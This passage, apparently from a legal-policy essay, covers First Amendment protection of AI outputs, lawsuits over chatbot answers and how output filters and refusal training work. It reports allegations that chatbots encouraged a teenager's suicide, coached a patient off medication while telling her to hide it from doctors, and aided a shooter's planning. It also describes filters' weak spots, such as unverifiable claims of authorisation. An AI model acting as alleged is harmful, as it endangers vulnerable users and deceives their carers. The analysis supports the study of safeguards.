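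Listeners have also lost in court. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court accepted that their First Amendment interests were at stake but upheld the refusal because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason". Barthold calls the case a wash. It shows that a court can recognise a listener's right and still protect it very weakly.

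### The company's editorial choices

Barthold's other argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed and excludes some under its own standards. Barthold argues that an AI company does much the same when it trains a model and sets its guardrails. At a NetCaucus (2026) panel, Barthold, by then at the trade group NetChoice, extended the argument to a model's sense of humour and how firmly it pushes back when a user is wrong.

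*Moody* leaves room for doubt about whether a model's answers are protected speech. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determines which ones are hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar question, noting that even the people who build such systems don't fully understand their decisions. None of the four justices decided the matter. Barthold thinks that requiring a human choice behind each output is legally wrong and unworkable.

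Volokh compares the AI company to a newspaper publisher, who hires reporters and sets procedures without writing the articles. The comparison is fair but limited, because an editor can read an article before it runs, while nobody at an AI company reads the answer before the user does. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a more cautious position at the same panel, saying that some of a developer's design choices are expressive, many are not, and it is hard to tell them apart.

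The editorial argument is weaker for hazardous instructions, because the large companies train their models to refuse such requests, and an answer that gets through contradicts that editorial choice. A developer that advertises an "uncensored" model would have a better claim, since it has chosen to exclude nothing. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal trial judge in San Jose ruled in August 2026 that the amendment protects a company's decision to block content but not its decision to recommend it. Techdirt strongly criticises the ruling. If other courts extended it to chatbots, it would weaken even the "uncensored" developer's claim, because it might protect refusals but not answers.

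### Whether anyone is speaking at all

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a model's outputs aren't protected because no one with First Amendment rights is communicating through them. The model itself has no such rights. The company isn't communicating, because it built the model to say essentially anything, including things its staff have never considered or would reject. Salib illustrates this with the many possible answers to "What is your favorite number?" The company also couldn't easily use the model to express its own thoughts, because the model learned its weights in training and nobody can read them well enough to predict what it will produce. The user isn't communicating either, because people ask a model questions to get something other than their own thoughts. Corporate ownership of the model doesn't change this, since a corporation's speech rights derive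 from those of the people in it.

The argument is strongest for the kind of answer that the sample law forbids, because no one at the company wrote the instructions, believes them worth saying or wants them said. The argument is weaker for answers that a developer has deliberately shaped, such as a standard reply about a contested election. Salib allows for narrow exceptions, and Volokh is right that training can build a company's outlook into its model.

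Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, dismisses the search for a human speaker as a distraction. Courts have protected corporate speech, anonymous speech and, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), violent video games whose events depend on what the player does. Lyons concludes that protected expression must be communicative but need not come from a human at the moment of utterance. These examples don't quite prove that, because an anonymous pamphlet still has an author and people wrote the video game's characters and dialogue. Lyons's stronger point is that recipes and instruction manuals count as speech, so hazardous instructions can't be excluded merely for being practical.

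Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further than Salib. They argue that a model has no intention to communicate, that text without such an intention isn't speech, and that nobody can have a right to hear what isn't speech. They point out that no binding US precedent protects anything created without significant, intentional human involvement. They limit the claim to general-purpose models and accept that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model toward a particular output.

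If users have no right to receive a model's answers, it is hard to see what in the First Amendment would stop a government from banning answers on other topics too. Volokh asks about a state law against AI output that criticises the government, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar example, an order that chatbots may recognise only two genders. Atkinson and colleagues hedge by calling the user's right "either weak or no" right at all, and only a weak right would help against such laws.

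Salib avoids most of this difficulty by giving outputs some protection. A person may have a protected interest in listening to a speaker who has no rights, and on that basis Salib would uphold a restriction that serves a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest, which is essentially the *Mandel* test. Suppressing criticism of the government is not a legitimate interest, so the law in Volokh's example should fail. But the Court in *Mandel* deferred to the government because the case concerned admitting foreigners, over which Congress has unusually broad power. A court reviewing an ordinary state law on software could well apply *Lamont* instead. Volokh and Salib agree that users have an interest in hearing what a model produces, and differ mostly over which of these two precedents sets the level of protection.

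Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, wants the lenient test for a practical reason. Salib argues that effective safety laws will have to limit outputs, because nobody can write safe behaviour into a model's weights or predict its answers. The laws must also apply well before a catastrophe, when the state could not meet *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement. In Salib's view, a law drafted narrowly enough to survive strict scrutiny will therefore deliver far less safety than one drafted to be effective. These consequences make the classification important, but they can't settle which classification is right. Salib also understates the alternatives. Lawmakers could require screening of synthetic DNA orders or the removal of hazardous material from training data without limiting any model's answers, although it is uncertain how much either measure can achieve alone.

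### AI as a tool for the user's own speech

People also use models to draft, edit and research things they intend to say themselves. Volokh compares a model used this way to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public because the recording makes later speech possible, even though the person filming isn't yet saying anything. Barthold made the same point about newspapers at the NetCaucus panel, saying that the First Amendment still applies when a state taxes a paper's ink but leaves its articles alone.

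Salib accepts that AI can be a tool for speech but concludes that regulating it calls for only intermediate scrutiny. Courts apply that standard when the government regulates the means of speaking, such as loudspeakers or radio waves, because such rules burden speech only indirectly. This middle view gives the user's interest some weight without requiring the state to show that it chose the least restrictive law possible.

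But courts usually reserve intermediate scrutiny for laws that are neutral about content. A city may limit the volume of loudspeakers, but a ban on using them to discuss abortion would face strict scrutiny. The sample law looks more like the ban, because it applies only when the model produces text on a particular subject. That is why Volokh can start from the same comparison with cameras and still expect the ordinary rules on content-based laws to apply.

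The state's best response is probably *Paxton*, in which content-based age checks received only intermediate scrutiny because they served the state's existing power to protect children. A state defending the sample law would need a comparable power to keep weapons instructions from someone. If the law covered only users who had revealed a criminal purpose, the state might have that power under the exception for speech integral to crime. It is much less clear that the state has any power to keep the instructions from users who are merely curious.

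The tool argument also protects only people who can say that the answer will become part of later speech. That includes a novelist or journalist who wants to describe a chemical attack, but not a person who wants to carry one out. The sample law applies to both, and a company deciding what to block often can't tell them apart.

### The sample law under each view

| View of the answer | Whose right the law burdens | Likely test | Prospects of the sample law |
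|---|---|---|---|
| Information that users may receive (Volokh, Barthold) | The user's | Strict scrutiny, unless an exception applies | Uncertain |
| The company's editorial product (Barthold) | The company's | Strict scrutiny | Uncertain, but a company that already tries to block such answers has a weak claim |
| A tool for the user's speech (the middle view) | The user's, indirectly | Intermediate scrutiny, if the court treats the burden as incidental | Probably valid |
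| Speech from a source without rights (Salib) | The user's, weakly | A legitimate, bona fide interest | Valid |
| Not speech (Atkinson and colleagues) | Nobody's, or almost nobody's | A rational basis | Valid |

The law might survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass killing is as compelling an interest as a state can have, and even Salib, who wants to avoid the test, thinks some narrowly drawn rules might pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding review to a federal ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups and upheld it. But that ban covered only help to known groups, whereas the sample law forbids the same answer to every user. A challenger would argue that the state could instead give verified scientists access, control ingredients or prosecute attackers, and would ask why libraries and search engines remain free to supply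 the information. The outcome would depend largely on whether the state had evidence that a model gives novices substantially more help than those sources do.

Atkinson and colleagues observe that, if outputs were protected, a rule against telling users how to build a bomb might count as a prior restraint. That term fits a licence requirement, or an order to install a government-approved filter, better than it fits a fine imposed after the answer. But the sample law still puts heavy pressure on the company to filter in advance, and a court might consider that effect.

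The choice of view therefore matters more for laws that go beyond the very worst instructions than for laws limited to them. If the legislature replaced "expert-level instructions for making a biological or chemical weapon" with "dangerous information about biology or chemistry", the new law would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, because it would cover much of a university course. It might survive Salib's test if the state's purpose was honest. Barthold expects most current proposals, such as bans on expert advice from AI or on companion chatbots for minors, to fail strict scrutiny. These proposals also restrict much more than instructions for mass murder.

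### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida confronted the issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide. Its account of the facts comes from the complaint, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app that lets users talk with invented characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters modelled on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations were often romantic and sometimes sexual. Within months he had become withdrawn and left his school's junior basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his troubles to social media.

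In February 2024, a teenager's parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the chatbot character he loved that he could "come home right now". He received a reply urging him to do so, and took his own life moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked. Her claims included negligence, a defective product, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

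The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of her claims, because the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that a company can assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law that discriminated among its customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage. The defendants had compared their chatbots with video game characters and with people on social media. Conway replied that they needed to explain the resemblance, and that they had failed to articulate "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She relied on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, and thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the case in which a language model, rather than a human, makes the choice.

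Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, since Florida's strict liability rules cover only products. Courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products. She held that the app was a product for claims based on defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims based on the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead. They included a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing by supplying computing services tailored to Character Technologies. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, Twitter had offered a general service to everyone.

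Free-speech groups objected strongly to the ruling. FIRE, which defends individual expression, urged an immediate appeal and warned that early rulings on a new technology can become defaults for decades. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the output often reflects human expression, including the user's own instructions, and reported that the judge had declined to send the question to a higher court early. Some of the criticism overstates the ruling, which left the defendants free to make a better argument later. But Conway did not explain why, after letting the company rely on its users' right to listen, she still looked for a human choice on the company's side. Barrett's opinion could not provide that explanation because it concerned a platform's right to moderate posts.

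The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the order, so *Garcia* doesn't establish that AI output is unprotected. The order binds no other court, and it leaves open whether a fuller argument would have succeeded and which test would then apply. It also doesn't address a statute that forbids answers on a given subject. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case in which the court applied ordinary defamation law, as though the output were a publisher's speech.

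### Cases since *Garcia*

The closest current test of an output rule is a lawsuit over a Minnesota law that bars companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part absent from the original photo. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law was overbroad and content-based. The trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused on September 4 to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it was signed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment.

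On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts normally consider who is likely to win before granting such an order, so it is somewhat encouraging for xAI. But Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reports that the order was a single sentence with no reasons, so it doesn't show how the judges view AI output. A full decision may still avoid the broad question of whether AI output is protected speech, because sexual images of real people raise privacy interests that weapons instructions do not.

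In a lawsuit closer to the problem of hazardous instructions, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. The judge could dismiss the case for lack of knowledge or duty without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are protected speech.

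## Liability for answers: information or product

A lawsuit can work like an output rule even when no legislature has passed one. If a company has to pay damages for an answer its model gave, every developer has a reason to block similar answers. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks these cases may restrict chatbots more than legislation does.

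The First Amendment applies to private lawsuits over speech because of *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over factual errors in an advertisement. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applied even though the dispute was between private parties, because a state uses its power when its courts award damages for speech. But many suits over harmful information fail under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, before a court has to decide the constitutional question. They fail because courts treat information differently from objects.

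### The mushroom book and the aeronautical charts

In 1988, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to gather wild mushrooms, ate them, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had not written or edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

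The judges distinguished the book as an object from the ideas in it. The object may be a product, so a publisher could be liable if, in Tone's example, the binding exploded. The ideas are not a product, because product liability law deals with tangible things such as tires and insecticides. The mushroom pickers proposed a narrower rule covering only instructions for dangerous physical activities. The court thought nobody could draw that line reliably and feared that authors would avoid any topic that might lead a reader to get hurt.

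The pickers also argued that the publisher had been negligent in not checking the text. The court held that publishers have no duty to investigate the accuracy of their books. They can take on that duty, as the magazine *Good Housekeeping* once did by putting its guarantee seal on a product. The court cited similar rulings about a nursing textbook, a diet book and a metalsmithing manual. It also refused to require a warning that the book was incomplete, since the publisher would have to check the text to know what to warn about.

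However, several courts, including the Ninth Circuit itself, had treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), for example, the chart omitted the highest land around a landing site. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit described such charts as technical tools, like compasses. A compass maker is liable if the needle points the wrong way and someone is injured as a result. The court considered a mushroom guide more like a book about how to use a compass.

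This distinction is rather weak, because both the chart and the mushroom guide did harm by misinforming someone who relied on them. Perhaps the best defence of it is that a pilot follows a chart like an instrument, while a reader has time to weigh what a book says, though someone comparing a mushroom with a description in a field guide isn't weighing very much either. The court added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" may also resemble a compass. This was an aside in a case about a book, under California law, and it settled nothing about software, but it is still useful to anyone suing an AI company.

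### Book, chart, stranger or professional

Courts have existing rules for at least four things that a chatbot might resemble.

| Comparison | Example | Strict product liability | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book | *Winter* | No | No |
| A chart | *Fluor* | Yes | Yes, as for other manufacturers |
| A stranger's advice | *Yania v. Bigan* (1959) | No | Usually not |
| A professional's advice | A psychiatrist treating a patient | No, because it is a service | Yes |

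Tone favours the comparisons with a book and a stranger. A chatbot that explains a scientific concept or suggests how to fix a leaky roof does much the same job as a library. One current case is very close to *Winter*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. But OpenAI's position is weaker than the mushroom publisher's in one respect, because OpenAI built the system that composed the answer, while the publisher passed on a text that other people had written.

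In *Yania*, a coal operator taunted a business visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the operator owed him nothing, since an adult can decide for himself whether to listen. In both *Yania* and *Winter*, the people hurt had acted on someone else's words. Someone shot or poisoned by a chatbot user never had the chance to ignore the advice, so the listener's ability to decide for himself doesn't explain why the victim should bear the loss. Tort law can instead spare the company because the attacker's own crime comes between the chatbot's answer and the injury.

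Instructions for a weapon are most dangerous when they are accurate, so the victim of an attack can't argue, as the victim of a faulty chart can, that the product was defective because it was wrong. The victim has to argue instead that refusing was part of what the company designed the model to do. The company's own rules may support that argument. The court in *Fluor* stressed that the chart had fallen short of its own design standards, and OpenAI publishes a specification for its models' behaviour and usage policies for its customers. An answer that violates these rules looks more like a malfunction than like an idea in a book.

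A chatbot comes closest to a professional when it gives one person continuing, individual advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan. They allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model produced a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and advised her to hide the plan from her doctors, and that she then died. A doctor who did this would have breached a duty of care. It is much less clear whether a company has the same duty when it holds no licence and none of its employees has spoken to the patient.

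### What a plaintiff has to prove

An AI company may first invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think it is unlikely to cover most generated answers, because the model produces new text. Protection is more likely if a model only quotes existing pages, as search engines do in result snippets. They also point out that this could discourage companies from training models on examples written by their own staff, which is often the safer method, because the more a company does so, the more it looks like the creator of the answers.

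Under **strict product liability**, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The plaintiff is most likely to fail at showing that the harm came from a product. Another federal appeals court rejected a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons was defective after her son's suicide, because the alleged harm came from the ideas in its storylines. The judge in *Garcia* partly avoided this problem by treating the chatbot app as a product only for defects in its design. Plaintiffs add that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product and supplies the same software to everyone. That is a good argument about the software, but it is harder to combine with the claim that a particular user received personal coaching, which sounds more like a service.

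Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused. A jury could well find a breach if a careful company would have used a better filter, so the main obstacle is establishing a duty. In a recent case, a family sued Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide and tried to avoid cases like *Winter* by blaming the recommendation algorithm. The court answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim." Courts also consider how foreseeable the harm was and how much a new duty would burden the community. Tone concedes that repeated warnings about a model's help with wrongdoing would strengthen the argument that the harm was foreseeable, but thinks the burden on speech should still weigh against a duty.

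An older California case is more helpful to plaintiffs. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station broadcast updates on the location of a travelling disc jockey during a contest in which teenagers raced to find him. Two of the teenagers caused a fatal crash, and the state's highest court upheld a verdict against the station. A chatbot, unlike a book, can prompt people who are already acting, as the station did. But the California court limited its ruling to the facts of the case, and the Ninth Circuit saw no resemblance between those facts and publishing.

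**Aiding and abetting** claims usually fail for lack of intent, though Paladin Press had conceded intent in the *Hit Man* case. Henderson and colleagues suggest that an AI company might still be liable if it instructs the staff who rate answers to reward helpfulness in every case, and a rater knowingly makes the model better at assisting with crimes. They expect such cases to be rare and hard to prove.

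### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Accounts differ on whether he wounded five or six other people. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder. His trial has been delayed until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026).

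The evidence includes more than 200 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, which state officials say contain advice on weapons and on when the campus would be busy. In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges that over several months Ikner also wrote about loneliness, depression, extremist politics and earlier school shootings, and that on the day of the attack he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university. Some of the answers, such as the busiest hours at the student union, would be harmless if given to almost anyone else. Joshi argues that the conversations taken together revealed a plan, and that ChatGPT neither stopped them nor flagged them for a person to review. No court has tested these allegations.

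In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) explains his theory. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal in it, and his prosecutors had told him they would bring a murder charge against a person who gave these answers. But the comparison assumes that someone at OpenAI understood what Ikner was planning, which the state would have to prove.

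The state has therefore subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats, going back to March 2024. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, Uthmeier wants to know "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Proof that someone should have acted would support a negligence claim, but it would not ordinarily make that person an accomplice to murder. Uthmeier called the investigation uncharted territory.

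Joshi filed her suit in federal court on May 10. Her claims against OpenAI are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligent entrustment, and wrongful death (News4JAX, 2026). Negligent entrustment usually applies to someone who hands a dangerous object, such as a car, to a person obviously unfit to use it. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have suspended Ikner's account but kept supplying him. This claim works much like an access rule, because it depends on whether Ikner should have had the model at all. The claim is again weakest on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about one user.

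Others have also sued, including Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Another complaint in the same court, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, also names Sam Altman as a defendant.

An OpenAI spokesman quoted in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and did not encourage illegal activity. This is a reasonable argument about causation. If the same facts were easy to find by searching, the model helped little and the attack might well have happened without it. The argument does less to answer the allegation that OpenAI kept serving a user whose messages had become alarming. Nor could a developer use it if a model gave a novice expert help with a biological weapon that no public source provides. If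 OpenAI won in Tallahassee because the information was public, the ruling would therefore not protect it in the cases that worry governments most.

OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss Joshi's suit, as Law360 reported. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on that request and no reported criminal charge against the company.

Florida also filed its own civil suit in June. Its Attorney General alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so state judges will hear its consumer-protection claims.

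*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated but separate suits that eight more attorneys general filed on October 14. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, while OpenAI presented it as safe. The claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe may be the easiest to defend in court because it concerns the company's statements about its own service, so a judge need not decide whether a model's answer is information or a product.

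### Whole subjects or particular conversations

Tone's main objection to liability is that developers can't review answers in advance, so they would have to respond by blocking whole subjects. Tone expects some of the most useful everyday advice to disappear first, such as help identifying a cavity or choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom.

Plaintiffs reply that they object to coaching, not general information. In a suit against Google, a father alleges that its Gemini model sent his son on violent "missions" before the son's suicide. He stresses that the instructions referred to real companies, coordinates and infrastructure, and that his son was emotionally vulnerable. Tone agrees that a stranger who explains in general how people rob banks differs from one who knows the plan, coaches the robber through it and suggests where to hide the money. But Tone doubts that a developer could track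 enough context to know what each user intends.

How far Tone's prediction holds depends on the duty courts impose. If companies were strictly liable for every medical error, the prediction would be persuasive, because a company can't tell in advance which answers are wrong and could most easily avoid liability by refusing to discuss medicine. A duty to respond when a user reveals a violent plan would not restrict general answers about chemistry or firearms. But it would require companies to monitor conversations, and they would sometimes mistake a novelist for an attacker.

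Companies also already use some of the context that Tone thinks they can't be expected to track. According to Joshi, one of ChatGPT's replies to Ikner mentioned that he had recently become a Christian, which he had told it earlier. If OpenAI can use a customer's history to personalise answers, it is harder to argue that using the same history for safety is impractical, though this doesn't show that software can reliably recognise a real plan.

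### From a bad answer to a defective model

In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the company could have made its product safer, typically by comparing it with a feasible alternative. The argument therefore soon moves from what the model answered to how the company built it. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the proposed alternatives include filters on requests and answers, software that detects a user's intent, and carefully vetted training material. One claim is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT so that it was "capable of producing unsafe instructions". On that theory, the product was defective before Ikner typed anything, so the claim is about a capability.

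Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, objects that a new label doesn't change what such a suit punishes. In *Garcia*, the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words, so Lyons would apply strict scrutiny and thinks similar claims would probably fail. Lyons relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected people who picketed a military funeral with offensive signs. The family had sued for emotional distress, a claim not defined by topic or viewpoint, but a jury could not decide it without judging the message.

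This objection is strong against the claim that ChatGPT should have been unable to give certain answers, because a jury would have to decide which answers were too dangerous. It is weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have flagged Ikner's conversations for review. That claim depends on what Ikner wrote and what OpenAI then failed to do, so Joshi could make it even if ChatGPT had refused every question. She would still need to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to act.

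A suit over a chatbot's answers can also seek limits on developing models. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September Uthmeier asked a court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The suit accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes. An order against developing models without guardrails would restrict models that have never answered anyone. It would be a capability rule written by a judge, without the definitions and thresholds that a legislature can set.

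California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and oversight, according to 凤凰网's *上市前夕，OpenAI被索赔133亿元* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying CNBC's coverage. Depending on what the court orders, California might obtain through the lawsuit some of the precautions that SB 1047 would have required if the governor had not vetoed it.

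Uthmeier is also seeking a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. A statute could create the duty that courts have refused to impose on publishers, and could make it irrelevant whether a chatbot is a product. But it could not remove the First Amendment objection, which a company could raise before anyone had been hurt.

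## Filtering answers: what is caught and what is wrongly blocked

A company that faces fines or damages for its model's answers has to stop the hazardous ones within seconds, too quickly for a person to review them, so it relies on software. The software lets some hazardous answers through and blocks some harmless ones. The practical effect of an output rule depends largely on how often each mistake happens and whom it affects.

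### Refusal training and filters

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers collect hazardous and harmless requests, pair each with the response they prefer, and adjust the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to refuse the hazardous requests and answer the harmless ones helpfully. The model also comes to refuse new requests that resemble the hazardous examples. Nobody can tell from the weights exactly which requests it will refuse, and strengthening its tendency to refuse often makes it refuse harmless requests too. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests in security-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

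Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because each is based on a "constitution", a written list of rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that international law controls most strictly. Developers use a language model to write sample conversations, some that the rules allow and some that they block, and train the filter on them. The filter then scores each conversation on how hazardous it appears, and the system blocks the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

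Anthropic's original system used one filter for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the question. While the model writes, a program called a probe, which needs very little computing time, scores every conversation using the model's internal calculations. If that score is high enough, a slower filter also examines the conversation, and the system blocks the answer only if a weighted average of the two scores is high too. Developers can therefore set the probe's threshold low, since its false alarms use some computing time but don't by themselves cause a refusal.

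### Thresholds and the user's purpose

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more hazardous conversations but also blocks more harmless ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake, but for any given filter someone still has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds by deciding how many refusals they would tolerate, choosing levels at which the filters refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

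Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude Fable 5, a powerful model it released in June 2026. It added what it calls a safety margin, blocking requests that are very likely harmless but look too much like hazardous ones. For computer security, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It prohibits work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work such as penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. It allows much of the "low-risk dual use" group but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. It intends to allow all benign work, such as fixing known flaws, though the filters sometimes block that too.

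A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which the filter can't reliably determine from the text. A user can claim to have permission, but the software can't verify this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version, reports that the underlying model accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model.

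In biology, too, legitimate research can resemble harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Someone planning harm can describe their work as this kind of research.

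Filters are poorly suited to laws like § 842(p) that depend on intent or knowledge. A filter can respond to a purpose that the user states, such as a planned attack, but otherwise it can screen only for the subject and the level of detail. A company that uses filters to comply with an intent-based law will in practice apply a content-based rule to its customers.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose people have 10 million conversations about science with a model each day, and 100 of them are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 hazardous conversations, miss five, and flag about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 500 would be right. Harmless conversations outnumber hazardous ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many more flags than the hazardous conversations do.

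| False-alarm rate | Hazardous conversations stopped | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | About 50,000 | About 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 95 | About 5,000 | About 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | About 100 | About 49% |

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after the filter flags a conversation. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the model still answers 99.95% of harmless conversations, and a student whose question the filter blocks can usually look it up in a textbook. Blocking 5,000 harmless conversations a day may be justified if it even slightly reduces the chance of mass killing.

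Human review, which Vandana Joshi says OpenAI should have used before the Florida State University shooting, is harder to justify on these numbers. If each review took five minutes, 50,000 flags a day would need about 520 full-time reviewers, and 5,000 would need about 52. Reporting every flag to the police would be worse, since even at 5,000 flags a day about 98% of reports would concern innocent people.

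The example also suggests that China's 5% limit on excessive refusals is too loose to copy. At that limit, a model could wrongly refuse about 500,000 of these 10 million daily conversations. An American law that borrowed the idea would need a much lower limit, and far more than 500 test questions to check it. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would usually produce no false alarms on a test that small.

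### The nuclear filter

Published accuracy figures often come from small tests, including those for the nuclear filter that Anthropic announced in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that National Nuclear Security Administration staff spent a year testing Claude for dangerous knowledge. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help to separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let the company use it.

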